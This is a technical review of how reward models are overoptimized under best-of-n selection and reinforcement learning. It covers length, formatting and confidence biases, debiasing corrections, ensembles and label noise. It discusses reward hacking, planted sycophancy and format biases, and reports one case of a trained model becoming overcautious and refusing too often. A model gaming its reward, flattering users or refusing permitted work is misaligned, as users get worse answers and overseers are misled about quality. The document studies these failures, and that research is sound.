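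Ghate and colleagues varied the confidence of whole responses, along with their verbosity, reading difficulty and warmth, and also report that reward models prefer confident language by default. Their questions are about values and mostly have no correct answer, so this preference isn't a side effect of confident answers being right more often.

### Where the preferences come from

The comparisons used to train reward models contain patterns that have little to do with quality. Bharadwaj and colleagues examined 2,500 comparisons from the Skywork data used to train all four of their reward models. When only one of the two responses was structured, it was preferred 65.5% of the time; when only one contained jargon, the figure was 54.4%.

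The Bradley–Terry formula turns such an imbalance into a bonus. If a reward model had nothing else to go on, it would fit the first figure best by scoring structured responses higher by

log(0.655/0.345) = 0.64.

The bonus for jargon would be 0.18. Even a modest bonus decides every comparison in which the two responses are otherwise equal, so a 65.5% tendency in the data can become an 89.5% preference in a rewriting test. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that reward models amplify small imbalances in the data. But part of the apparent amplification comes from counting only which version scored higher, not by how much. The human majority vote rose to about 90% on the same pairs.

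More data of the same kind won't necessarily remove the bonus. Lamparth and colleagues point out that many reward functions can fit the same comparisons equally well. If the structured responses in the data are also the better ones, we can't tell from any number of such comparisons whether people chose them for their structure or their content.

The source of the preference for length is harder to identify. Length correlated with the preferred response about as much in the Skywork comparisons as in the rewritten pairs, where people tended to prefer the shorter version. Longer responses therefore had no obvious advantage in the Skywork data, yet the reward models trained on it preferred them 60.1% of the time. The models may have learned to reward something that usually accompanies length, such as detail, or inherited the preference from the language models they were built on.

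The underlying language model makes a difference. The three Skywork-V2 models went through the same training process. Of the two with 8 billion parameters, the one based on Qwen3 lost 13.9 points when correct maths solutions became longer, and the one based on Llama lost 7.5.

The developers of the four newer models in the maths test curated the training data to remove the preference for verbose responses, and Fein and colleagues attribute the reversed preference to this effort. The same models also penalize hedging more than the older DeBERTa model does, losing 23 to 31 points of accuracy compared with 9. The DeBERTa model started with lower accuracy, so the comparison doesn't show that the bias has grown.

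Human taste is a good explanation for reward models' preference for lists but a poor one for their preference for length. It is a plausible explanation for their preference for a confident tone, but this link has not been measured. *The Polite Liar* (2025) asserts that raters penalize admissions of uncertainty and often choose a confident, slightly wrong response over a careful, accurate one. It cites the summarization study by Stiennon and colleagues for this, but participants in that study compared summaries, not hedged and confident answers to questions. Showing human raters the hedged and direct answers that Fein and colleagues used would test whether reward models learned this preference from people.

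## Does selecting for those features cause the decline?

No published experiment has traced a decline in gold reward to length, formatting or a confident tone, though several provide part of the evidence. To establish that a feature such as length causes the decline, experiments would have to show that best-of-n picks longer responses as n grows, that the extra length makes those responses worse, and that gold reward stops falling, or starts falling only at a larger n, once the reward model no longer favours length.

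### Which features become more common as n grows?

A reward model can favour a feature on average while best-of-n almost eliminates it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) derives the condition for a feature to spread, using sycophancy, the tendency to agree with or flatter the user, as its main case. Let g be 1 for responses with the feature and 0 for the rest. With the usual best-of-n weight of n·qⁿ⁻¹, the share of winners with the feature differs from its share in the base policy by

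Cov(g, n·qⁿ⁻¹).

At n = 2, a response at quantile q of the ranking has weight 2q, so a feature becomes more common if responses that have it rank higher on average. At large n, only the top of the ranking matters. Suppose half of all responses flatter the user, and these fill the ranking from the 40th to the 90th percentile. Flattering responses then make up 0.9ⁿ − 0.4ⁿ of the selected responses. That share rises from 50% at n = 1 to about two thirds at n = 3, then falls to 35% at n = 10 and 4% at n = 30.

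Early results on sycophancy were similarly mixed. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) applied best-of-n with the preference model Anthropic used to train its assistant Claude 2. Selection made the assistant's feedback on a text more biased towards the user's opinion of it. But it reduced two other kinds of sycophancy: giving answers that match the user's stated belief, and repeating the user's mistakes.

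The evidence on formatting comes from *From Lists to Emojis* (2024), in which researchers planted a significant format bias in a reward model by adding less than 1% of biased data to its training set. Best-of-n readily exploited the bias. The researchers suggest that changing a response's format is usually easier than improving its quality. The experiment shows that a format preference can change what best-of-n selects but, because the bias was planted, doesn't measure how much format contributes to declines with ordinary reward models.

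We can estimate the growth in length from its correlation with score. Lamparth and colleagues sampled 64 responses per prompt from Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct and report this correlation within prompts for the five reward models in the earlier length tests. If score and length are jointly normal with correlation ρ, the highest-scoring of 64 responses is on average 2.34ρ standard deviations longer than a typical one.

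| Reward model | ρ, everyday instructions | Implied change in length | ρ, GSM8K | Implied change in length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 0.168 | +0.39 | 0.297 | +0.70 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 0.134 | +0.31 | 0.022 | +0.05 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 0.065 | +0.15 | −0.005 | −0.01 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 0.088 | +0.21 | −0.024 | −0.06 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | −0.061 | −0.14 | 0.030 | +0.07 |

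Best-of-n sampling should select much longer answers only with the DeBERTa model on GSM8K. Length accounts for 9% of the variance in scores (ρ²) in that case and less than 3% in every other.

The smallest Skywork model is evidence against length as a general explanation. Its scores barely vary with length on GSM8K, yet Yu and colleagues found that accuracy on GSM8K declined when it was used to select answers. They used a larger language model to write the answers, so the correlation between score and length may have been different. A correlation over all responses can also miss a preference that appears only among the highest scores. If neither possibility holds, something other than length caused that decline.

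### Longer answers are sometimes better answers

Gold reward may rise even when a feature such as length increases. Shinoda and colleagues had reward models pick the best and worst of five responses to each prompt, then trained language models on those pairs. With FsfairX as the reward model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct's responses became 20% longer. Its win rate against GPT-4 Turbo still rose from 26% to 38% after the judge's verdicts were adjusted for length.

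Five candidates are too few to reach the usual decline, so this result doesn't show that length is harmless at n = 500. None of these studies reports whether the longer or more heavily formatted winners at large n are also the ones with low gold reward, which is the comparison needed to answer the question.

### Correcting for length at n = 64

Lamparth and colleagues ran the most direct test of removing a preference, applying two published length corrections to the same five reward models. One method finds a direction in the reward model's internal activations that separates long responses from short ones, and removes it. The other fits a smooth curve of score against length across all prompts and subtracts it from the scores. For each of 807 GSM8K problems, each corrected reward model chose the answer it scored highest out of 64. The table gives the accuracy of the chosen answers, with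 the correlation between score and length in brackets.

| Reward model | No correction | Direction removed | Curve subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAssistant DeBERTa | 32.8% (0.297) | 36.4% (−0.005) | 32.3% (0.015) |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 68.3% (0.022) | 68.5% (−0.007) | 68.3% (0.112) |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 8B | 71.9% (−0.005) | 71.9% (−0.008) | 71.3% (0.134) |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen3 0.6B | 65.8% (−0.024) | 65.7% (−0.013) | 66.2% (0.074) |
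| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 71.5% (0.030) | 71.3% (0.001) | 67.9% (0.146) |

Only the DeBERTa model has a substantial length preference. Subtracting the curve and removing the direction from the activations both brought the correlation between its scores and length close to zero, but only removing the direction improved accuracy. If the length preference had lowered accuracy by 3.6 points, both methods should have helped, unless subtracting the curve introduced new errors. The direction may also carry information other than length, and removing that information could explain the gain.

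In the last column, the curve gave four reward models an unintended preference for long answers. The AllenAI model lost 3.6 points. The Qwen-based Skywork model with 8 billion parameters acquired nearly as strong a preference but lost only 0.6, and the other two lost nothing. The harm from a preference for length therefore depends on the reward model.

This accident probably happened because the curve was fitted across different prompts. Hard problems tend to have long solutions and low scores, so the curve can slope downwards, and subtracting it then adds a bonus for length within each problem. On everyday instructions, the same method slightly raised the average correlation within prompts, where best-of-n selects, from 0.103 to 0.116. The method would have looked successful from the pooled correlation alone, which fell on average from 0.316 to 0.037 in absolute value.

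On those instructions, a judge compared the answers chosen with and without each correction, again adjusting for length. Answers chosen after removing the direction won 51.5% to 54.4% of comparisons for four reward models and 46.2% for the AllenAI model. Answers chosen after subtracting the curve won between 48.2% and 51.2%.

These results are all at a single n. A correction that added 3.6 points at every n would raise the whole gold curve but leave its decline just as steep, so we can't tell even from the DeBERTa result whether the correction would delay or prevent a decline.

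### What other debiasing studies measured

Most work on debiasing aims to improve the final responses, and few of its experiments vary n. Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, trained a small network to predict a reward model's score from length alone. They then trained the reward model to keep predicting human preferences while making its scores uncorrelated with the small network's predictions. In the fitted relation, scores increased with length among short responses, levelled off among longer ones and sometimes fell slightly for very long ones.

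Zhao and colleagues report that the corrected reward model chose less verbose responses and had a better length-controlled win rate, as judged by GPT-4. They tested best-of-n only at n = 8. The best-documented peaks in gold reward come at several hundred samples, so this experiment probably stopped long before any decline.

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, tried to reduce several biases with one method. They group responses by an unwanted feature, such as length, and penalize the reward model during training when its score distribution differs between groups. To test the method on sycophancy, they created a bias by starting the preferred response with "Yes, you are right." 80% of the time and the rejected one 20% of the time. They report that the method reduced sycophancy, length bias and other biases. However, they offer it as an addition to reinforcement learning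 and don't report a gold curve for best-of-n.

Shinoda and colleagues instead changed the reward model after training. They found the neurons whose activity correlated most strongly with five features, including length, paragraph breaks and bold text, and fixed those neurons at their median values. They compared this with simpler corrections for length, using the best-and-worst-of-five training described above. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct trained with FsfairX, the win rates against GPT-4 Turbo were:

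| Correction | Length-controlled win rate | Ordinary win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 37.8% | 49.7% |
| Fixed penalty per character | 44.0% | 46.9% |
| Curve of score against length | 43.1% | 47.1% |
| Neurons fixed at their medians | 39.5% | 51.2% |

Whether the simple corrections helped depends on which win rate one trusts. The curve had a similar effect on RM-Bench, which tests whether reward models favor style over substance. FsfairX's accuracy rose from 49.8% to 80.1% when the worse response was more stylish, and fell from 88.4% to 59.6% when the better response was more stylish. Its overall accuracy stayed at 71.3%, as the correction moved errors from the first group of comparisons to the second.

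### A length penalty that increased overconfidence

Removing one preference can also make another more harmful. Lamparth and colleagues call this "reward bias substitution", and their main demonstration uses reinforcement learning. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct to score highly on the Llama-based Skywork reward model, with a penalty for length:

training reward = reward-model score − λ × (number of tokens)/100.

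They ran 600 training steps with each of three penalties, repeating each run with four random seeds. Afterwards they asked the trained models general-knowledge questions from TriviaQA and had them state their confidence in each answer. They also tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects.

| | Before training | λ = 0 | λ = 4 | λ = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length in tokens | 192 | 204 | 188 | 170 |
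| Average stated confidence | 81% | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| TriviaQA accuracy | 56% | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| MMLU accuracy | 60% | 61% | 61% | 62% |

Responses were 17% shorter with the strongest penalty than with no penalty. Stated confidence rose by four points and TriviaQA accuracy fell by 15 points, though the final accuracy had a wide confidence interval of 29% to 52%. Sycophancy, measured by how often the models abandoned correct answers when the user objected, did not change significantly.

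The gap between confidence and accuracy grew by 19 points, of which only four came from higher confidence. The increase in confidence therefore seems unlikely to have caused the loss of accuracy. Lamparth and colleagues suggest that the length penalty removed hedging, which reward models already penalize. They did not test whether the reward model's higher scores for confident answers caused the change, or whether the models had begun to refuse more questions.

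In the runs without a penalty, training against the uncorrected reward model made responses slightly longer but didn't reduce accuracy. The experiment therefore shows that the correction created a problem, but it doesn't explain a decline under the uncorrected reward model, because there was none. The same loss couldn't occur in best-of-n, which leaves the language model unchanged and so can't make it worse at unrelated questions.

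Best-of-n has its own form of substitution, however. Suppose that

proxy reward = V + L + C,

where V is quality, L is length and C is confidence, all independent with variance 1. The best of 100 responses is on average 2.51/√3 = 1.45 standard deviations above the mean on each. If we remove L from the score, V and C both rise to 2.51/√2 = 1.77, because each now accounts for half of the score's variance instead of a third. The winners are better and also more confident. If too much confidence eventually makes answers worse, correcting for length could bring that harm on at a smaller n.

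Real features are also correlated, so correcting for one can favour another. Lamparth and colleagues analysed 14,375 responses from eight language models to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Responses that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, so a penalty on length could favour sycophancy. None of the 30 published works on debiasing that they surveyed reported enough about other features to rule out substitution.

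One experiment bears directly on whether removing a length preference prevents a decline. Miao and colleagues (2025) applied a length penalty during reinforcement learning, and the win rate as judged by GPT-4 still fell late in training. The remaining problem was that the model had become overcautious and refused too often. This is evidence that length is not the only cause of decline under reinforcement learning, though best-of-n might behave differently.

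### Penalizing unfamiliar answers

One experiment did remove most of the decline across a whole gold reward curve, but it penalized unfamiliar answers in general rather than a specific feature. Yu and colleagues trained a small network to reproduce the reward model's internal activations on ordinary answers from the base policy. The network makes larger errors on answers unlike its training answers, so its error measures how unfamiliar an answer is. They subtracted a multiple of this error from the reward model's score and selected the answer with the highest adjusted score from up to 512 samples.

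| Problems | Reward model alone, peak and n = 512 | With the penalty | Penalty alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3%, 71.5% | 82.6%, 81.1% | 81.3%, 80.3% |
| MATH-500 | 11.5%, 8.5% | 12.3%, 10.1% | 13.6%, 11.9% |
| BIG-Bench Hard | 17.3%, 1.7% | 18.5%, 11.0% | 22.9%, 22.1% |

The penalty removed about four fifths of the fall on GSM8K, half on BIG-Bench Hard and a quarter on MATH-500. The researchers had trained the network only on GSM8K training questions, which may explain why the penalty worked best there. How the researchers measured unfamiliarity also mattered. When the network learned to reproduce random features instead of the reward model's own, GSM8K accuracy at n = 512 never rose above 74.9%.

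Yu and colleagues suggest that the reward model rewards verbosity as if it were quality. Their evidence is that it ranked the long wrong answer without hash signs, described earlier, first among 1,000 and a short correct answer 976th. The two answers are to different questions, and the paper doesn't compare the length of winning answers at different n.

Format is at least as likely an explanation. The researchers describe the hash signs as common in the familiar pattern, so if the grader can't parse answers without them, the penalty could raise measured accuracy just by favouring answers the grader can parse. Choosing the most familiar answer and ignoring the reward model gave a higher peak than using the reward model on all three sets of problems, which would fit this explanation.

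The experiment doesn't separate random from systematic error either. A reward model that is merely less accurate on unfamiliar answers will give a few of them very high scores by chance. Penalizing unfamiliarity would remove those answers as well as any that scored highly because the reward model consistently overrates answers like them.

### When length carries real information

A longer answer may contain more of what the user needs, so rewarding length may be partly correct. Lamparth and colleagues cite work by Bu and colleagues (2025) on two ways of making reward models less sensitive to length. Both methods lowered overall accuracy in predicting preferences and more than doubled the failure rate on prompts where people preferred the longer response.

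In the V + L + C example, removing L can help or harm, depending on the base policy. When length and quality are unrelated among the base policy's responses, removing L raises the quality of the best of 100 from 1.45 to 1.77. When their correlation is 0.5, removing L lowers it from 1.88 to 1.77. The reward model is the same in both cases. For reinforcement learning, Lamparth and colleagues similarly prove that tests on a fixed collection of responses can't establish whether a correction will help, because that depends on the language model it is used with.

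A failed correction is weak evidence that length was harmless. Removing the length preference may have prevented some bad selections but also discarded useful information, and an average result combines both effects.

### A gold measure with the same taste

If the gold measure also favours long answers, it can hide a decline that length causes. This is a particular concern in Gao and colleagues' experiments, because the proxies were trained on the gold model's labels and could have learned any bias toward length in them.

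The earlier example of an overlong answer shows the effect. There the proxy reward was A + L, where A is the quality of the content and L is the length, and the gold reward was A − 0.3L². Suppose the gold model also rewards length as the proxy does, and outputs A + L − 0.3L² instead.

| n | True quality | Gold model's score |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.65 | 2.42 |
| 1,000 | 0.55 | 2.84 |
| 10,000 | 0.33 | 3.05 |

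True quality peaks near n = 80, but the gold model's score keeps rising until about n = 500,000. A researcher who stopped at n = 60,000 would see no decline in the gold score.

The decline that Gao and colleagues did measure must therefore come from something on which the proxy and gold models disagreed. Length could still be responsible if the gold model gave moderately higher rewards to longer responses and the smaller proxies exaggerated this effect. The gold model might also have penalized responses that people would have liked, which would make the measured decline larger than the real one. Comparing the features of the winning responses at each n would help distinguish these possibilities, but the published curves show only the rewards of those responses.

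Language models acting as judges have a similar weakness. Lamparth and colleagues collect evidence that such judges favour verbose answers and respond to length differently from people. A length-controlled win rate corrects for part of this, but it can shift when answer length changes. Lamparth and colleagues recommend a judge whose criteria are independent of the reward being optimized, since a judge with the same criteria will tend to agree with the proxy.

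### How much of the decline has a named cause?

No study has measured how much of a gold curve's decline is due to length, formatting or confident tone. The closest figure for length is the 3.6 points that the DeBERTa model gained at n = 64, and the second correction casts doubt on whether length was responsible even for that. Best-of-n exploited a planted formatting bias, and formatting plausibly contributed to the declines that Yu and colleagues measured, but this is untested. Reward models strongly favor a confident tone, but no best-of-n experiment has tracked this preference as n grows.

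Gold reward can also decline without an identifiable feature causing it. In Yano and colleagues' account, it is enough for wrong answers to have more widely spread scores than correct ones. Length or tone could contribute to that spread, but a typical within-prompt correlation of 0.10 between score and length would account for only about 1% of the variance in scores.

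## How much of the error comes from chance in training?

In one large experiment, chance in training accounted for roughly a quarter of the variation in reward models' scores. Chance can also determine whether a gold curve declines, since reward models trained on identical data have differed in whether their curves did. Averaging several reward models removes much of the chance error but not the errors they all share.

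### Shared error and chance error

Suppose a developer trains many reward models by the same recipe, changing only the random seed or the sample of comparisons. The error of model s on a response y is then

e_s(y) = b(y) + ε_s(y),

where b(y) is the average error over all the models that the recipe could produce. This is the shared error, and the remainder, ε_s(y), is the chance error. If the chance errors of k models are independent with variance σ², averaging the k scores reduces that variance to σ²/k and leaves b(y) as it was.

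The models in a real ensemble usually have more in common than the recipe, such as the same pretrained language model or the same mistaken labels. Their chance errors are then correlated. With correlation ρ, the variance of the averaged chance error is

σ²(ρ + (1 − ρ)/k),

which stays above ρσ² however many models the developer adds. What counts as chance therefore depends on what the developer redraws. Mislabelled comparisons are a matter of chance if each model gets freshly labelled data, but five models trained on the same wrong labels may all learn the same mistakes.

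Error due to chance in training differs from independent noise because it can be systematic within one model. Suppose the weight that a reward model puts on length varies between seeds, with a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Most of a typical model's length preference is then due to chance, but the model applies that preference to every response it scores. Averaging five models reduces the standard deviation to 0.22 and leaves the mean at 0.2.

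After training, both parts are fixed, and best-of-n can select for either. For example, let gold reward be normal with variance 1, and suppose there is no shared error. The chance error is normal with a standard deviation of 0.5 on the 90% of responses that resemble the training data, and 3 on the unfamiliar 10%. Familiarity is unrelated to quality. Best-of-n gives these average gold rewards:

| Selection by | n = 10 | n = 100 | n = 1,000 |
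|---|---|---|---|
| One reward model | 1.1 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average of five | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.8 |

With one reward model, gold reward peaks near n = 20. Beyond that, unfamiliar responses that the model scores too high by chance are selected more and more often. Averaging the scores of five reward models delays and reduces the decline but doesn't eliminate it. If all five had made the same errors, averaging them would have given the same results as using one.

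### What changes with the seed

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, separated chance in pretraining from chance in fine-tuning. They pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each one five times as a reward model, which gave 25 reward models per size and task. The pretraining runs differed in their initial values and in which part of the text collection they covered. The fine-tuning runs used the same human comparisons with different seeds.

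Accuracy on held-out comparisons had a standard deviation of less than one percentage point across seeds. But when two reward models from different pretraining runs scored the same 16 candidates, they ranked different candidates first more than half the time.

Eisenstein and colleagues also recorded how the other reward models scored each winner. Subtracting the average score of a single draw gives the apparent gain from selection:

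| Task, size of reward model, n | Gain by the selecting model's own score | By models with the same pretraining | By models with different pretraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit summaries, 220 million, 64 | 1.39 | 1.32 | 1.11 |
| Reddit summaries, 770 million, 64 | 2.12 | 1.96 | 1.56 |
| Reddit summaries, 3 billion, 64 | 2.21 | 1.96 | 1.68 |
| Assistant dialogue, 220 million, 32 | 1.61 | 1.48 | 1.25 |
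| Assistant dialogue, 770 million, 32 | 1.56 | 1.41 | 1.24 |
| Assistant dialogue, 3 billion, 32 | 1.71 | 1.51 | 1.38 |

Between 89% and 94% of the gain also appeared in the scores of models with the same pretraining, and 74% to 81% appeared in the scores of models with different pretraining. If the scores of two models are jointly normal with equal variance, this share equals the correlation between them. On that assumption, 19% to 26% of the variance in scores came from chance, with the fine-tuning seed alone accounting for 6% to 11%. The rest combines real quality with error the models share, and comparing reward models can't separate the two.

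Between n = 2 and the largest n, the confirmed share fell by less than four percentage points in every row. In the invented example with unfamiliar responses, it would fall from about 60% at n = 2 to under 20% at n = 100. So up to n = 64, there is little sign that these reward models make the rare, large chance errors that could turn a gold curve downwards, but most measured declines begin at larger n.

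Ensembles of five reward models did better with different pretraining seeds than with different fine-tuning seeds, at every model size and on both tasks. With the 3-billion-parameter models, summaries chosen by a single reward model beat the base policy's summaries 85.3% of the time. Averaging over fine-tuning seeds raised this to 87.3%, and averaging over pretraining seeds raised it to 90.0%. On dialogue, the corresponding figures were 77.9%, 80.5% and 81.6%.

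The judge was a larger reward model trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may share some of their errors. When a separate language model, PaLM 2, was the judge, ensembles with different pretraining seeds still did better on summaries, but on dialogue the two types of ensemble did not differ significantly.

### Can an ensemble stop the decline?

Best-of-n never reached a decline in that experiment, since the scores from other reward models were still rising at the largest n. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) went much further, to n = 12,500. The study repeated Gao and colleagues' design with open models, using a gold model of 7 billion parameters and proxies that mostly had 44 million. The five proxies in each ensemble shared a pretrained base and training data, and differed only in the initial values of the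 output layer and the order of the data.

Coste and colleagues trained one set of proxies on correct labels, as Gao and colleagues had, and another with 25% of the labels reversed to imitate disagreement among human labellers. They combined the five scores by taking the mean, taking the lowest, or subtracting from the mean a penalty proportional to their variance.

| Selection by | Correct labels | 25% of labels reversed |
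|---|---|---|
| Single proxies, averaged over five seeds | Decline hard to observe | Declines |
| Mean score | No decline | Declines |
| Lowest score | No decline | No decline |
| Mean minus variance penalty | No decline | No decline |

The ensembles improved final gold reward over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with correct labels and 75% with reversed ones.

Proxies trained with different seeds gave different results even when every label was correct. Gold reward did not decline under the proxy with the highest validation loss, but it did under others with lower losses. These proxies had the same data and pretrained base, so the seed must have caused the difference. This also counts against Gao and colleagues' conjecture that two reward models with the same test loss are equally robust to selection.

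The kind of error that remained after averaging the proxies trained on reversed labels is less clear. Taking the lowest score and penalizing variance both rely on disagreement among the proxies, so neither would correct an error that all five made to the same degree. The remaining decline must therefore have involved responses on which the proxies disagreed.

The example with unfamiliar responses shows how this could happen with chance error alone. The variance among five scores averages 7.2 for unfamiliar responses and 0.2 for familiar ones. A penalty of half the variance, the strength that worked best for Coste and colleagues, would lower the score of an unfamiliar response by 3.6 points on average and that of a familiar one by 0.1. But proxies may also share an error on the responses they disagree about. A penalty on disagreement would then remove some shared error too, as Yu and colleagues'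 penalty on unfamiliar answers may have done. So the penalty's success doesn't establish that the error was due to chance.

The choice between the three methods affected the final answers less than the curves suggest. At n = 12,500, with reversed labels, the answer chosen by the mean had higher gold reward than the one chosen by a single proxy on 57.8% of prompts. The figure was 58.3% for the lowest score and 58.2% for the variance penalty. Averaging therefore beat a single proxy almost as often as the other two methods did, even though its gold curve had started to fall.

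### Errors that the whole ensemble made

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less favourable conclusion about ensembles, mostly from reinforcement learning. They trained language models with progressively weaker penalties for moving away from the base policy and scored the results with the larger reward model. For dialogue with the smallest reward models, the score peaked at 1.43 and then fell to −0.35 when they trained against a single reward model. It fell from 1.50 to 0.04 with an ensemble of five fine-tuning seeds, and from 1.75 to 1.22 with an ensemble of five pretraining seeds.

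They then looked for changes in the text that the ensemble of pretraining seeds had failed to prevent:

- In dialogue, the share of answers containing a list rose to about 50%. In the human comparisons it was about 8%, among preferred and rejected answers alike.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length, and the longest passages copied from the post also doubled.
- News summaries trained for factual accuracy became shorter and left out numbers.

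The reward models mostly produced the same changes when used alone. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that all members of an ensemble may extrapolate in the same wrong direction far from the training data, in which case disagreement among them would not reveal the error.

The two studies conflict less than their conclusions suggest. Coste and colleagues claim that ensembles practically eliminate the decline in best-of-n, while Eisenstein and colleagues describe failures under reinforcement learning, which moves much further from the base policy. Coste and colleagues also found that under reinforcement learning, ensembles only reduced the decline unless combined with a small penalty for moving away from the base policy.

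The studies also differed in which errors they could detect. A gold curve can keep rising while the selected answers acquire a shared fault, if other improvements outweigh the fault or the gold measure has it too. Coste and colleagues trained their proxies on the gold model's labels, so an error common to both would not appear in the gold curve. Eisenstein and colleagues used human comparisons and examined the text, which can reveal such errors. Neither study trained each model on a new sample of comparisons, so neither measured how much error comes from chance in which comparisons were sampled.

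Later work has concentrated on reducing the computing resources that ensembles need. *Scalable Ensembling For Mitigating Reward Overoptimisation* (2024) compared three separate reward models with a single model that had three output layers. Under reinforcement learning with an ordinary reward model, gold reward rose and then fell. The model with three output layers gave most of the improvement that a full ensemble gave over one reward model. *UMM-RM* (2025) summarizes another comparison, in which ensembles whose members had separate adapters (small sets of extra weights inside the network) resisted reward hacking better than those whose members differed only in the output layer. This result follows from the formula for correlated errors if members that share more of their network make more similar mistakes.

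### Wrong labels and small datasets

Reversing labels at random adds chance error without adding a lasting bias. If a proportion η of labels is reversed, the observed probability that y₁ beats y₂ changes from P to

η + (1 − 2η)P.

If a fraction η of labels is flipped at random and η is below one half, the response that would have won more than half of its comparisons still does. With unlimited data, a reward model could therefore recover the correct order, which is all that best-of-n uses. With limited data, wrong labels make the model's estimates less precise. At η = 25%, the average signal in each label is halved, so estimating P − ½ with the same relative precision takes at least four times as many comparisons.

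Khalaf and colleagues trained 44-million-parameter proxies on 10,000, 20,000, 46,000 or 80,000 comparisons, with either none or 25% of the labels reversed, using four seeds for each combination. They found declines in gold reward even when no labels were reversed. The declines were more pronounced with reversed labels and more visible with less data. This shows that gold reward can decline without label noise, but they don't report how many runs declined, so we can't tell how much more frequent label noise makes declines.

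A less visible peak may not mean a better proxy. Khalaf and colleagues suggest that with more training data, some errors could appear at small n, so that gold reward falls immediately and never peaks. In some runs gold reward did fall from the second sample onwards, which independent noise can't cause. If the seed or the reversed labels caused these declines, then chance in training produced an error that depends on quality.

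Aouad and colleagues covered a wider range of data. They trained proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 comparisons labelled by their gold model. For each proxy they found the value of n with the highest gold reward, and they fitted the height of the peak by

a + b√(log M),

where M is the number of comparisons. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons increases √(log M) by only 40%.

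They repeated the experiment for the 0.6- and 1.7-billion-parameter proxies with noisy labels, drawn at random by the Bradley–Terry formula, which changed 33.6% of the labels. The formula for peak height still explained 95% to 96% of the variation, compared with about 99% for correct labels. For the smaller proxy, log M fitted the noisy results slightly better than its square root did, though the difference wasn't significant.

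The two kinds of label noise are hard to compare by percentage. Coste and colleagues reversed labels regardless of how different the responses were. Errors under the Bradley–Terry formula are mostly between responses of similar quality, where they do less harm. Aouad and colleagues' result concerns only the peak gold reward, so it doesn't show whether gold reward falls more steeply afterwards when the labels are noisy.

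### Does limited data predict a fall?

Aouad and colleagues explain the slow growth of the peak with a model in which the gold rewards of possible responses are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. Each response is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. They prove that any selection method using M comparisons and a KL divergence of at most K from the base policy has an average gain of at most

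σ√(2 · min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

The two terms come from separate limits. First, a policy that stays within K of the base policy can't gain more than σ√(2K), regardless of how much information is available. Second, M comparisons involve at most 2M responses, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt, and the data provide no information about the quality of any others. The gain therefore can't exceed the expected maximum of about 2pM normal draws. The same bound holds with noisy labels, because label errors can't raise either limit.

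This bound levels off as K grows and never falls. Because it is only an upper limit, actual gold reward could still decline, but nothing in the model implies that it would. Aouad and colleagues rely on Gao and colleagues' measurements for the eventual decline.

Expected gold reward cannot decline in the setting used to prove that a gain of this order is achievable. The proxy in that proof is the expected gold reward given the comparisons, so the selected response's expected gold reward equals its proxy reward. Allowing a larger divergence can only raise the highest attainable proxy reward, and expected gold reward rises with it.

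Chance error therefore causes a decline only if responses are ranked by scores that haven't been adjusted for uncertainty. In the example with unfamiliar responses, the expected gold reward is 0.8 times the score for a familiar response and 0.1 times the score for an unfamiliar one. Ranking responses by these expected values, with the same single reward model, gives gold rewards of about 1.3, 2.2 and 2.9 at n = 10, 100 and 1,000. The adjustment works by discounting unreliable high scores, without giving the reward model any new information about quality. The same correction would work for shared error if the developer knew how large it was on each type of response, but disagreement between seeds reveals only the chance error.

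### Accuracy doesn't determine the outcome

If the noise were Gaussian, accuracy on pairs of responses would be enough to predict how well selection works. Let ρ be the correlation between proxy and gold reward among the responses to one prompt. With normal gold reward and independent normal noise, the proxy orders a random pair correctly with probability

½ + arcsin(ρ)/π.

Best-of-n with the proxy then achieves, at every n, a fraction ρ of the gain from selecting by gold reward. A reward model that ranks 75% of pairs correctly would achieve 71% of the possible gain, and one that ranks 65% correctly would achieve 45%. Two reward models with the same accuracy would have the same gold curve, and it would not decline.

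Wen, Lou and colleagues tested whether accuracy has this predictive power in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024). They trained ten reward models from the same 8-billion-parameter language model, reversing a different proportion of the training labels for each. They then treated each model in turn as gold and the other nine as proxies. For each of the 90 pairings, they compared the proxy's accuracy on RewardBench with the fraction of the possible gain it achieved.

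The correlation was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.64 for reinforcement learning. More accurate proxies usually did better, but proxies of similar accuracy could achieve quite different fractions of the gain. Wen and colleagues also derived how overoptimization should depend on accuracy, assuming regressional Goodhart with normally distributed reward and noise. Here too, reward models of similar accuracy behaved quite differently.

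The discrepancy doesn't seem to arise because the pairs in RewardBench come from many language models, although accuracy on them could differ from accuracy on the candidates that best-of-n has to rank. When Wen and colleagues measured accuracy on responses from the language model used for selection, its rank correlation with the outcome of best-of-n was 0.64, lower than the 0.75 for the original pairs. The proxies differed only in their training labels, which the researchers had reversed at random, yet the resulting errors did not behave like Gaussian noise whose size could be inferred from accuracy.

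## Is the decline a case of regressional Goodhart?

The decline is not regressional Goodhart in the strict sense, because the noise in the original definition never makes gold reward fall. Researchers also use the term in looser senses that cover some or all of the declines. The choice of meaning matters because a developer who blames independent noise will try different repairs from one who thinks the reward model fails on unusual answers.

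### The four types

Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart’s Law*, use "Goodhart effect" for cases where optimization makes the statistical relation between a goal and its proxy collapse. They distinguish four types:

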